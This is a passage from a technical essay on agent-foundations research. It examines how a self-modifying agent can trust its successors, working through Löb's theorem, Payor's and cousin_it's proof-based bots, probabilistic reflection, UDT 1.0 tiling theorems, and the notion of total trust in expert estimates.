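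2. For Bot₁, this means that PA proves good₁(Bot₁) ↔ ∀Y (□good₁(Y) → good₁(Y)).
3. Suppose Bot₁ accepted itself. PA would then prove the right-hand side for every Y, including Refuser, a program that always refuses chocolate. So PA would prove □good₁(Refuser) → good₁(Refuser).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove good₁(Refuser). It also proves the opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

### Proving that a proof will exist

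Payor's second definition puts a □ in front of the condition on successors:

good₂(X) ↔ Choc(X) ∧ ∀Y (Acc(X, Y) → □good₂(Y)).

In words, X is good₂ if it accepts the chocolate and PA proves that each successor it accepts is good₂. Let Bot₂ accept the chocolate and accept Y exactly if □good₂(Y). Putting Bot₂ into the definition gives

good₂(Bot₂) ↔ Choc(Bot₂) ∧ ∀Y (□good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y)).

Choc(Bot₂) follows from the source code, and the rest has the form "if P, then P". PA therefore proves good₂(Bot₂), and Bot₂ accepts itself.

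To accept itself, Bot₁ would have to get from "PA proves that Y is good" to "Y is good". Bot₂ only has to establish that the proof exists, and its own code guarantees that. As a result, Bot₂ knows less about each later generation. Suppose it accepts Y, and Y may go on to accept Z, which may accept W:

| Program | What PA proves about it |
|---|---|
| Y | Y accepts the chocolate |
| Z, if Y accepts it | PA proves that Z accepts the chocolate |
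| W, if Z accepts it | PA proves that PA proves that W accepts the chocolate |

Anyone who believes that PA is sound can remove these layers. Bot₂ is good₂. Whenever a good₂ program accepts a successor, PA proves that the successor is good₂, so by soundness it is good₂. Every program in a chain that starts with Bot₂ is therefore good₂ and accepts the chocolate. This argument works in PA(1) but not in PA.

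Payor's working theory is that Bot₁ fails because a proof of fixed length would have to guarantee future proofs of any length, whereas Bot₂ needs only a proof of any length for each successor as it arises. However, the derivation for Bot₂ does not depend on proof length. It works because the definition requires a successor to meet exactly the condition that Bot₂ checks.

### Earlier versions of the idea

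Payor credits the idea to Giles, a forum user who suggested it in 2012 in the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Giles called a program in Quirrell's game quasi-safe if it does not self-destruct at step 0, PA proves that it does not self-destruct at step 1, PA proves that PA proves that it does not self-destruct at step 2, and so on. Giles expected that a stronger logic could show that quasi-safe programs are safe, and that some quasi-safe program would accept all programs that PA proves quasi-safe.

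Fallenstein wondered whether this was closely related to Wei Dai's quining player. The two ideas coincide at least for the chocolate problem. Bot₂ accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts the chocolate and accepts only programs Z with □good₂(Z). Those Z are exactly the programs that Bot₂ accepts, so Bot₂ follows Dai's later rule, the one without numbered logics.

A reader of Payor's post objected that an equation like the one for good₂, with good₂ on both sides, usually has infinitely many solutions. An agent that used one solution would trust its exact copy but usually not a variant that used another. Payor replied that good₂ refers to itself only inside a □, so it can be constructed by quining. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. To see this, let good₂ and good₂′ both satisfy the equation, and let E be the sentence "good₂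 and good₂′ hold of the same programs". If PA proves E, then it proves that a program is good₂ exactly when it proves that the program is good₂′. The right-hand sides of the two definitions then agree, so E is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E and, by Löb's theorem, E.

### What Bot₂ accepts and refuses

Bot₂ accepts some programs besides itself that Bot₁ refuses. One such program accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only if the successor's code contains a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Bot₁ refuses this program because it is good₁ only if PA is consistent. Bot₂ accepts it because, if such a proof existed, PA would prove everything, including that the successor is good₂.

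According to Payor, Bot₂ also accepts Bot₁ and everything that Bot₁ accepts. The argument uses Löb's theorem again. Let S be the sentence "if PA proves that a program is good₁, it also proves that the program is good₂".

1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that it proves some program X good₁.
2. If X accepts Y, PA can confirm this by retracing X's computation. So PA also proves that Y is good₁.
3. By S, PA proves that Y is good₂. This holds for every successor X accepts, so X is good₂, and PA can prove it.
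4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

Step 2 holds for ordinary programs, which accept a successor after a finite computation, but it can fail for programs that use cousin_it's oracle. Suppose a program called Doubter refuses all successors and accepts the chocolate only if the oracle reports that PA does not prove 0 = 1. Doubter's parent always accepts the chocolate, and accepts Doubter only if the oracle gives the same report. PA proves that the parent is good₁, because whenever the parent accepts Doubter, Doubter accepts the chocolate. For the parent to be good₂, PA would have to prove that Doubter accepts the chocolate, and so prove its own consistency. Bot₂ therefore refuses Doubter's parent, although Bot₁ accepts it.

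Even among ordinary programs, Bot₂ refuses some that are safe. Payor's example is a bot that searches for a proof that a proof exists. Suppose it accepts Y if □□good₂(Y). For Bot₂ to accept this bot, PA would have to prove

∀Y (□□good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y)).

If Y is Refuser, this statement becomes "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible if PA is sound. Payor concludes from this example that Bot₂ still cannot trust its own logic in general.

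One repair would be to allow any number of nested □s, both in the definition and in the bot's test. The repaired bot would accept Payor's example, but Payor expected this repair to have difficulties too. The same argument with Refuser shows one of them, which is that the repaired bot has to refuse a bot that accepts a successor if PA proves that *some* number of □s is enough.

### Counting the steps to a loss

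cousin_it's own solution from 2017 compares the child with the parent. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. Let Stepper accept the chocolate, and accept Y exactly if PA proves:

For every n, if Stepper can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

Stepper accepts itself, because the condition is again "if P, then P" when Y is Stepper. If PA is sound, Stepper is also safe. It cannot lose in one step, because it accepts the chocolate. Any Y it accepts therefore cannot lose in one step either, so Stepper cannot lose in two. Then Y cannot lose in two steps either, and so on for every n.

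Because cousin_it was counting generations rather than computing steps, one reader's proposed counterexample fails. It is a program that runs Stepper to completion and then refuses the chocolate. It takes more steps than Stepper before refusing, but it loses in the first generation.

Stepper accepts every program that PA proves can never lose, and everything that Bot₂ accepts. A child that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that Stepper would accept cannot lose sooner than Stepper, and an argument like the one for S extends this to all of Bot₂'s choices. When programs can use the oracle, Stepper also accepts at least one program that Bot₂ does not, Doubter's parent. cousin_it had found a program that Stepper accepts and Dai's program refuses, but left it as a puzzle for readers, to which Doubter's parent is one solution.

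Stepper and Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism both count steps of safety, but cousin_it was unsure whether the two were related. Fallenstein's player has to prove that its child is safe for K steps, whereas Stepper needs only a comparison between its child and itself.

### How much smarter the child can be

With a provability oracle, no program can have more computing power than another. Suppose instead that each version of Bot₂ searches only a limited number of theorems. As with Fallenstein's players, the short proof that a version is good₂ does not depend on that version's search limit, so a parent can accept a child that searches far more theorems. The chain can continue forever without weakening the logic.

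However, the child cannot use a stronger logic. Suppose it looks for proofs of good₂ in PA(6) and is offered a new version of Quirrell's Tripwire, which accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor only if that successor contains a proof of 0 = 1 in PA(5). PA(6) proves that no such proof exists, so the child accepts this program. But PA cannot prove that the program is good₂, so the child is not good₂ itself, and Bot₂ refuses it.

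The chocolate problem also leaves no room for better decisions, because the right answer to the first question is always yes. Payor thinks the change adapts to the standard models of tiling, though it remains brittle. At the reservoir, A could call B careful if PA proves each action B takes safe and each successor B accepts careful. If an agent takes only provably safe actions and accepts only provably careful successors, PA can prove from its source code that it is careful. So A could accept such a B without knowing which gates it will open. But A would have proved only that B's actions will come with proofs of safety. The programmers would still have to rely on PA to conclude that the actions are safe.

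This approach works for dangers that every generation must avoid, but it can fail for a goal that some generation must eventually achieve. Call an agent ready if it presses a button or hands over to a successor that PA proves ready. Let Waiter be an agent that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. Waiter is then ready exactly if PA proves it ready. So PA proves □ready(Waiter) → ready(Waiter), and by Löb's theorem PA also proves ready(Waiter). Every generation passes the test but none presses the button, which is the procrastination paradox again.

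Yudkowsky objects that quining agents treat self-replacement differently from their other actions. His objection also applies here, because the question about successors is separate in the chocolate problem, which allows a separate rule for them.

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a companion post from 2017, cousin_it argued that accepting a successor is as hard as cooperating with another agent. In both cases, an agent has to rely on something as powerful and complex as itself, which it cannot fully understand. Some people hoped that self-modification would be a special case of utility maximisation, but cousin_it inferred that it would not. One reader pointed out that the two problems differ because a stranger can show fake source code, while a parent knows the code of the child it builds.

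## A child that maximises the parent's expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility can weigh a small risk against a large gain, whereas Bot₂ can only accept or refuse a successor. Suppose B has A's goals and probabilities, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. A then has a simple reason to leave B alone, because B will choose by A's own standard. But to use this reason, A needs beliefs about what B believes, and since the two agents think alike, these are also beliefs about A's own beliefs, which is where proof-based agents ran into Löb's theorem.

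### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's observation of 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. To see why, let L be a logic that can talk about the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences, and write □ᵣX for "X has probability at least 1 − r". The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be:

If L ⊢ (□ᵣC → C) for some r below 1, then L ⊢ C.

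The proof of the original theorem used three facts about provability. Their counterparts, for small positive numbers r, s and t, are:

(a) If L ⊢ X, then L ⊢ □ₛX.

(b) L ⊢ □ᵣ(X → Y) → (□ₛX → □ᵣ₊ₛY).

(c) L ⊢ □ᵣX → □ₜ□ᵣ₊ₛX.

Fact (c) differs from the original in the extra s. If X has probability at least 0.96, L can assign near certainty to X having probability at least 0.95, or at least 0.9599, but not at least 0.96. L can represent its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as we like but not zero.

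This margin stops the proof. Suppose L proves "if C has probability at least 0.9, then C". Let R be the sentence "if R has probability at least 0.95, then C". The first seven lines of the old proof now lead to "if R has probability at least 0.96, then C". Line 8 needs the same statement with 0.95, which is R itself. A smaller margin gives 0.9501, which is still too high.

Armstrong also had a counterexample, so no other proof could succeed where this one fails. Let C be "0 = 1". L proves that 0 ≠ 1, so by fact (a) it proves that "0 ≠ 1" has probability at least 0.99. If L also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that "0 = 1" has probability at most 0.01, and therefore that the statement "0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so L proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1".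 But L does not prove 0 = 1 unless it is inconsistent.

An agent with such a logic can therefore prove that it will never be 90 per cent confident that Boom is safe, whereas AI(7) could not prove the corresponding fact about its own proofs. But A still has no positive reason to trust B. Demski and colleagues remark that Armstrong did not give a tiling result. His argument also assumes that probabilities with these properties exist.

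### Christiano's reflection scheme

The mathematician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula True('φ') that holds exactly when φ is true. If one did, it could express the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed, in a draft released with MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), that a language can nevertheless contain its own probability function.

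Their function P gives every sentence a probability, and the language has a symbol for P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. P must be *coherent*, which *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* spells out as three conditions. Tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ. Ideally P would also describe itself perfectly. For every sentence φ and all fractions x and y,

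x < P(φ) < y if and only if P('x < P(φ) < y') = 1.

No coherent function can satisfy this. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". By the scheme, P(G) < 1 if and only if P is certain that P(G) < 1, which is to say if and only if P(G) = 1. The authors therefore kept only one direction:

if x < P(φ) < y, then P('x < P(φ) < y') = 1.

Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If P assigned it 0.4, P would be certain that the probability was above 0.3 and that the sentence was therefore false, so P would have to assign it 0. If P assigned it 0.2, the same reasoning would require P to assign it 1. That leaves exactly 0.3, but P cannot be certain of that value. P is certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and assigns probability 0.3 to it being just below 0.3.

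Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a function exists. The proof pairs each candidate function Q with the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form x < Q(φ) < y. At least one function must belong to its own set, and that function satisfies the scheme. The theorem gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that nobody had worked out whether the scheme would get a self-modifying agent past the Löbian obstacle.

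If A and B both used P, and P gave "opening gate 3 tonight is safe" a probability of 0.97, A could be certain that B's probability was between 0.9699 and 0.9701. This works for any one sentence. A runs into trouble when it tries to state the principle for all sentences at once, as it would need to do if it wanted to reason about B without listing cases. Suppose P were certain of its own coherence and of the general statement "for all φ, x and y, if x < P(φ) < y, then P is certain of this". Take G, "P(G) < 1", again:

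1. If P(G) were below 1, P would be certain of that and so of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) = 1.
2. P is therefore certain of G, and hence certain that P(G) < 1.
3. By the general statement, P is also certain that P is certain that P(G) < 1.
4. It follows that P is certain that P(G) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, strengthens this result. P cannot assign positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and a general reflection principle. This rules out the idea that motivated the post, that an agent might start with a little confidence in its own reflection principle and increase it by repeated conditioning. A weaker principle might still work.

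Computing P is a separate problem. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives a short argument that no program can compute a coherent P for a logic like PA. Such a program could approximate the probability of any sentence more and more precisely until it ruled out either 0 or 1. Since provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0, this would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. The post constructs a P that satisfies Christiano's scheme, but only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program stops. The construction also keeps the underlying logic from proving much about P, which makes P less useful to an agent reasoning about its own beliefs.

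Even if A had a coherent P, A would know too much about B, because a coherent distribution must give probability 1 to the output of any computation that finishes (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Uniform Coherence*, 2016). B's decision about gate 3 is the output of such a computation, so once A knew what B would observe, A would be certain of the decision before B had begun to think. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a tool with a similar drawback. It lets a program find out how likely another program is to give a particular output, even if both use the tool. A parent can then reason about a child like itself without paradox, but it does so by looking up what the child will do.

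### UDT 1.0 and the two buttons

Demski and colleagues set these difficulties aside at first. They assume that an agent has a probability distribution and can reason about its own expectations, and ask when such an agent would want to modify itself. The agent uses UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time. On observation o, it takes the available action a that maximises

EU(a at o) = the expected utility if "I do a when I observe o".

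It calculates this from the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It has only beliefs about its other actions, just as it has only beliefs about the weather.

These beliefs can lead it astray in the game with the red and green buttons, which pays $10 for green in both rounds, $5 for red in both and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks that its other press will be green with probability q, whatever it presses now. Then

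EU(green) = 10q and EU(red) = 5(1 − q).

Green is better if 10q > 5 − 5q, which means q > 1/3. So an agent will press red if it thinks the probability that its other press is green is less than 1/3. If q is 0.2, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. The agent reasons the same way in the other round, so it presses red twice and earns $5. Its low expectation of green turns out to be correct, but a high one would have been correct too, because the agent would then have pressed green twice. The agent has this problem only because the rounds look different. If it could not tell them apart, a single choice would settle both presses, and it would compare $10 for green with $5 for red.

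Suppose the agent has a third option in round one, to press green and rewire itself to press green in round two. This is worth $10 for certain, while red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent with q = 0.2 will rewire itself, so UDT 1.0 does not tile in this game. The parent does not trust its later self, even though both have the same goal and the same probabilities. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore assume the agent faces no coordination problem of this kind.

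### Assuming that the agent's choices fit together

The simpler of the two UDT 1.0 theorems in the main text of Demski and colleagues' paper assumes Policy Fairness, under which policies with the same outward behaviour are worth the same, and *Policy Coordination*. Policy Coordination requires that if some other policy π is worth at least as much overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then at every observation the agent must also judge π's action to be at least as good as the action from π*. The agent with q = 0.2 violates Policy Coordination because it values always pressing green at $10 and its actual policy at $5, but in each round it values pressing green less than pressing red.

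**Theorem.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, an agent that uses UDT 1.0 never has a strict preference for modifying itself.

**Proof.** Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action to every action that leaves it unchanged. It would take that action, so the action would be part of π*. Removing all self-modification from π* gives the effective policy eff(π*), and by Policy Fairness this is worth as much as π*. By Policy Coordination, the agent must then judge eff(π*)'s action at this observation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. But eff(π*) contains no self-modifying actions, so this contradicts the strict preference. ∎

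The result depends almost entirely on Policy Coordination, the assumption that wherever a better or equally good policy exists, the agent already sees the merit of each of its actions. Such an agent has no reason to interfere with its later choices, but the theorem does not explain how an agent comes to satisfy the assumption. Demski and colleagues make the same criticism of their own result, saying that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, rather than because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

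### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

In Demski and colleagues' other theorem, which needs five assumptions, the agent reasons about its decision rule. In the reservoir example, A chooses an action at the spring inspection. One option is to change the entry for a flood warning to "open gate 3". An action is *ordinary* if it modifies nothing.

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one entry in the policy. The entry must belong to a different observation, and the new action must be ordinary. A may rewrite its response to a flood warning, but cannot turn it into a further rewrite.
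- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a rewrite is worth exactly as much as going through the motions of rewriting when the entry already says what the rewrite would have put there.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: suppose that A searched for the best pair of actions, one for spring and one for the flood. A may not know what flood action the search would pick. But if A assumes that it will take whatever that is, and picks the best spring action to go with it, it must expect at least the value of the best pair.
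- *Action Coordination*: A is certain that the flood action it would judge best by itself is also the flood action in the best pair whose spring action is ordinary.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: A is certain that, whatever it does, it will be the action with the highest expected utility by its own estimates. It need not know which action that is.

For the argument, suppose A has the following estimates for pairs of ordinary actions:

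| Spring action | Open gate 2 in the flood | Open gate 3 in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the motions of rewriting | 65 | 70 |
| Clear the spillway | 90 | 80 |

Write EU(x, y) for the expected utility of doing x in spring and y in the flood, and EU(x) for that of doing x in spring with the flood action left open. The proof compares the rewrite with the best ordinary action in six steps:

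| Step | Expected utility | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU(rewrite) = EU(go through the motions, open gate 3) | 70 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 2 | ≤ the highest EU(x, open gate 3) for any ordinary x | 80 | Going through the motions is one possible x |
| 3 | ≤ the highest EU(x, y) for any ordinary x and any y | 90 | Opening gate 3 is one possible y |
| 4 | ≤ the highest EU(x, the flood action from the best pair) | At least 90 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
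| 5 | = the highest EU(x, the flood action that is best by itself) | Same as step 4 | Action Coordination |
| 6 | = the highest EU(x) for any ordinary x | Same as step 4 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The same steps work with any numbers and for any self-modifying action that the assumptions allow, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

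Up to step 3, A compares named flood actions, such as opening gate 2. From step 4, it instead considers an action described as "whatever my later calculation picks". It uses this description until step 6, where it drops it because A already knows that it will act on its calculation.

Action Coordination still excludes the agent that presses red. With q = 0.2, the best action by itself is red, but the best pair is green and green. With q = 0.5, green is best both by itself and as a pair, so the assumption holds. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, made a stronger assumption, that learning what the agent does in one situation never changes its best action in another. The button game violates this assumption for every q strictly between 0 and 1, because an agent that learned its other press was red would always want to press red too.

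### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle for actions, because A can trust its later self without knowing which gate it will open. However, Faith in Joint Argmax requires A to expect the later choice to have a value at least as high as a full search would find. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the principle.

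The difficulty doesn't show with two gates, because A can immediately see the best pair. Suppose the gates have 100,000 possible settings, and the best is worth 90 by A's own estimates. Before searching, A may well expect to find a setting worth about 85. If A is then offered a rewrite that fixes the flood response at the best setting, the rewrite is worth 90 by Fine-Grained Fairness. A prefers it, because 90 is more than A expects from leaving the choice open. But A gains nothing, since its later self would have found the same setting. A sensible agent would raise its expectation of the search as soon as it noticed a setting worth 90. The agent in the theorem takes all its values from one fixed set of probabilities, so those probabilities must be right from the start.

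A's expectation may also be too high. The assumption sets a minimum for it but no maximum, so an A that expected 100 from a search that finds 90 would also leave its later self alone.

The child in this theorem can therefore be smarter than its parent only in the narrow sense that it can have the computing power to find an action the parent has not found. Its estimates cannot be better than the parent's, because it judges every action by the parent's probabilities, and the parent must already expect a result as good as the one the search will produce.

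The limits on self-modification are obviously severe, as Demski and colleagues say. A new flood-forecasting program would change A's responses to thousands of gauge readings, but Limited Self-Modification lets A change its response to only one. Demski and colleagues believe they can relax this limit considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. If a rewrite changes an agent forever, the agent never finishes seeing the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience whether such rewrites are good.

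Demski and colleagues also do not construct an agent that meets all five assumptions. Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination both involve expectations about the agent's own expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's scheme allows this. Demski and colleagues think a version of the theorem within that scheme would be an improvement, though still unrealistic because no computer could run it.

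The scheme does not guarantee sensible decisions either, as a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed. Let G be the sentence "G has probability below 0.1", so that its probability is exactly 0.1. An agent can take $5, or a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The gamble is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9. But suppose the agent assigns probability 0 to taking the gamble. The scheme then hardly constrains its beliefs about the case in which it gambles, and it may believe that G is more likely than not in that case. It would then value the gamble at less than $5 and take the $5, which is consistent with its belief that it never gambles. Another commenter had found similar problems when applying the scheme to UDT.

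Demski and colleagues look for a more practical basis in logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but they have only conjectures about a tiling theorem in that setting.

### Probability or proof

In a forum discussion of his research plans, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks that probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough, and that the solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value better describes what agents do. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, than have an agent prove every action safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's Lemma.

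James Payor disagrees about where the difficulty lies. A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* had suggested accepting a successor if the risk is provably small and shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next. If the first rewrite has a risk of one in a thousand and each later one halves the previous risk, the total never exceeds one in five hundred, however long the chain. Payor agreed that a realistic system may need to settle for high probability. But he thinks that whatever works with probabilities can also work in logic, and that logicians still lack some of what they need to do it.

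The way the known solutions work gives some support for this. Armstrong's version of fact (c) loses a small margin whenever the agent reasons about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein's PPT.3 loses one step of safety whenever it relies on its own proofs. In both cases, the loss prevents Löb's theorem from applying. Christiano's function also resembles a logic in that it can endorse its own judgements one at a time but not all at once. Probabilities have an advantage because the margins can shrink, so an endless series of losses can add up to very little, whereas a parent that starts with K steps of safety and loses one per generation runs out after K generations.

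Payor calls his other concern grounding. If A trusts B because B's actions look good under some probability distribution, A needs a reason to think it can get sensible answers about safety from that distribution. The UDT 1.0 theorems don't provide one, because their assumptions don't require the agent's probabilities to be accurate. If A were certain that the valley could never flood, it might still satisfy all five assumptions, and it would then not want to change a child that was equally certain.

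## A child that makes better estimates than its parent

A child with better estimates could correct a parent that wrongly believes the valley cannot flood, but only by disagreeing with it. Suppose the parent, A, assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flood tonight. The child, B, will study the weather for longer and reach a different estimate, which A cannot yet know. A has to decide whether to let B act on that estimate. Philosophers ask a similar question about experts, and their answers describe what A would have to believe about B's estimates to let B act on them.

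### Adopting the expert's probabilities

The simplest rule is to agree with the expert. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 for a person's own later self. As *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) quotes the rule, if you suppose that you will later give a claim the probability r, your probability for it now must also be r. Haim Gaifman's principle of 1988 has the same structure, with an expert in place of the later self. For A and B, it reads

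P_A(C | P_B(C) = r) = r.

If A learned only that B assigns the flood a probability of 0.8, A would raise its own probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Philosophers call rules of this form *reflection principles*.

Reflection is easy to justify if B starts with A's probabilities and then learns something more. Suppose B will read a gauge that A cannot, and a high reading would raise the probability of a flood to 0.8. A would have drawn the same conclusion from the same reading, so it has no reason to object to B's estimate. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* gives conditions for a related principle, that an agent's present probability must lie within the range of its possible later ones. The principle holds for agents that always know what time it is and never forget anything. But if A expects B to lose part of its memory, or to treat a broken gauge as a working one, A shouldn't adopt B's probability.

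### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (*Deference Done Better*, 2021) point out that reflection fails for experts who are *modest*, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. For a program like B, modesty can amount to uncertainty about its own exact probabilities. A child that used Christiano's probability function would be modest, because it would know its own probabilities only to within a margin.

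Suppose A gives a flood a probability of 0.5 and knows that B will give it 0.9 if one is coming and 0.2 if not. If A learns that B's number is 0.9, it can infer that a flood is certain, but reflection would require A to stop at 0.9. B cannot make this inference because it isn't sure that its own number is 0.9. The same conflict arises whenever B is modest, meaning unsure of its own probabilities. If A supposes that B has particular probabilities, A must be certain that B has them, while B is not, so the two cannot agree on everything. Yet B's number is closer to the truth than A's 0.5 whether or not a flood is coming, so A would do well to rely on it.

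A popular repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert *would* have if it learned what its own probabilities were. In the example, B would then infer that a flood was coming and agree with A. But A can also satisfy this rule when B is a terrible expert. Suppose B gives a flood probability 0.2 when one is coming and 0.8 when none is. If B learned that its probability was 0.2, it would correctly infer that a flood was coming, so A satisfies the repaired rule. Yet A knows that B, without that information, will take the losing side of every even-odds bet on a flood.

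### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two rules. Write E_A(X) for A's estimate of a quantity X, meaning its expected value by A's probabilities, and E_B(X) for B's. A *totally trusts* B if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_A(X | E_B(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The condition means that if A learned that B's estimate of X was at least t, A's own estimate would be at least t too. Applying it to −X gives the same rule with "at most" in place of "at least". A totally trusts the B whose estimate is either 0.9 or 0.2, because A would move to 1 on learning that the estimate was 0.9 and to 0 on learning that it was 0.2. A doesn't totally trust the B whose estimate always leans the wrong way.

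The condition has to cover all quantities and not only the probabilities of claims. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that a similar rule for claims, including claims conditional on other claims, would be enough. A counterexample found with a computer showed that it is not. Here it is in terms of the reservoir, where opening gate 3 is worth 0 and keeping it shut is worth more or less depending on the weather:

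| Weather | A's probability | Value of keeping gate 3 shut | B's probabilities for dry, showers and storm if this is the weather | B's estimate of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.17 | 29 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Showers | 0.56 | −3 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Storm | 0.27 | −13 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

A satisfies the rule for claims, but B will keep the gate shut in all three cases. A expects this to be worth −0.26, so it would rather open the gate itself.

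### Letting the child decide

Total trust excludes such cases. The exact theorem is that A totally trusts B if and only if, for every decision, A expects letting B choose to turn out at least as well as any option A could pick itself. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds and that B chooses whatever is best for A's goal according to B's own probabilities.

The first half of the proof shows that if A totally trusts B, A will let B decide. Suppose, for contradiction, that A totally trusts B but expects some option O to do better than S, whatever B will choose. B might end up with any of several sets of probabilities. Call these the possible versions of B, and assume that each has a single best option.

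1. Some version of B must also expect O to do better than S. If none did, total trust would require A not to expect it either.
2. That version likes its own choice at least as much as O, so it expects its own choice to do better than S. This is possible because a modest B is unsure what S is.
3. Of all the versions, take the one that sees the greatest advantage in its own choice over S. Call its choice O* and the advantage t, which is above zero.
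4. Suppose A learns that B's estimate of O* − S is at least t. Then B must in fact be choosing O*, since otherwise it would see an even greater advantage in its own choice.
5. So O* and S are the same option, and A's estimate of O* − S is 0. B's estimate is at least t, which contradicts total trust.

For the other half, suppose total trust fails because A would value X at only 0.5 if it learned that B's estimate was at least 0.7. The choice is between X and a sure payment slightly below 0.7, with none of B's possible estimates between the payment and 0.7. B will take X exactly when its estimate is at least 0.7. A thinks X is worth only 0.5 in those cases, so it would rather take the sure payment every time than let B choose.

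This test differs from the preference test of Demski and colleagues, which is whether A wants to modify B. The forum post *local trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whom you totally trust about rain. When she says 75 per cent, you move only to 70, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still let her place your bets rather than place them without her forecast. But if you could edit Alice, you would make her act on 70 per cent. In the same way, A may prefer B's decisions to its own and still want to adjust B before building it.

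### Expecting the child to be more accurate

It seems natural for A to let B decide if A expects B to be more accurate. Dorst and colleagues prove that A totally trusts B exactly when, for every reasonable measure of accuracy, A expects B to score better. They call a measure reasonable if an agent always expects to score best by reporting its true estimate.

A can expect B's estimates to be more accurate by one measure and still expect a loss from letting B decide. Suppose A gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and knows that B will give it 1 if it is coming and 0.4 if not. This is a simplified form of an example that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew. A expects its own estimate to have a squared error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and B's to have a lower one, 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128. Now suppose an evacuation costs 0.3 and saves 1 if there is a flood. B will always order it,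 since B's probability is never below 0.4, and A expects a loss of 0.1.

If A turned itself into this B, someone could exploit the change. A would sell a ticket that pays 1 in a flood for 0.30, because it values the ticket at 0.20. After the change, B would buy the same ticket back for 0.35. The agent would lose 0.05 whether or not it floods. According to Dorst and colleagues, an agent is open to a sure loss of this kind whenever it changes its probabilities to ones it does not totally trust.

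*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a new proof of the link between trust and accuracy. The proof makes the link less surprising because it uses a measure of accuracy, due to Jason Konek, that is based on how well an agent decides which gambles to accept. An agent makes an error when it accepts a gamble that will lose or refuses one that will not. Its inaccuracy is the total size of these errors across all possible gambles, with some gambles weighted more than others. If A fails to trust B about one gamble, it also fails to trust B about a region of similar gambles. Some reasonable measure gives this region so much weight that A expects to be more accurate than B.

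### The same accuracy with a different goal

So far B has wanted what A wants. To see how much depends on this, consider a choice between a bet that pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a safe option that pays 0.6. A gives the claim a probability of 0.5, so it would choose the safe option. B will judge the claim correctly nine times in ten, whether it is true or false.

| Who chooses | Average payoff if the claim is true | Average payoff if it is false | A's expectation |
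|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
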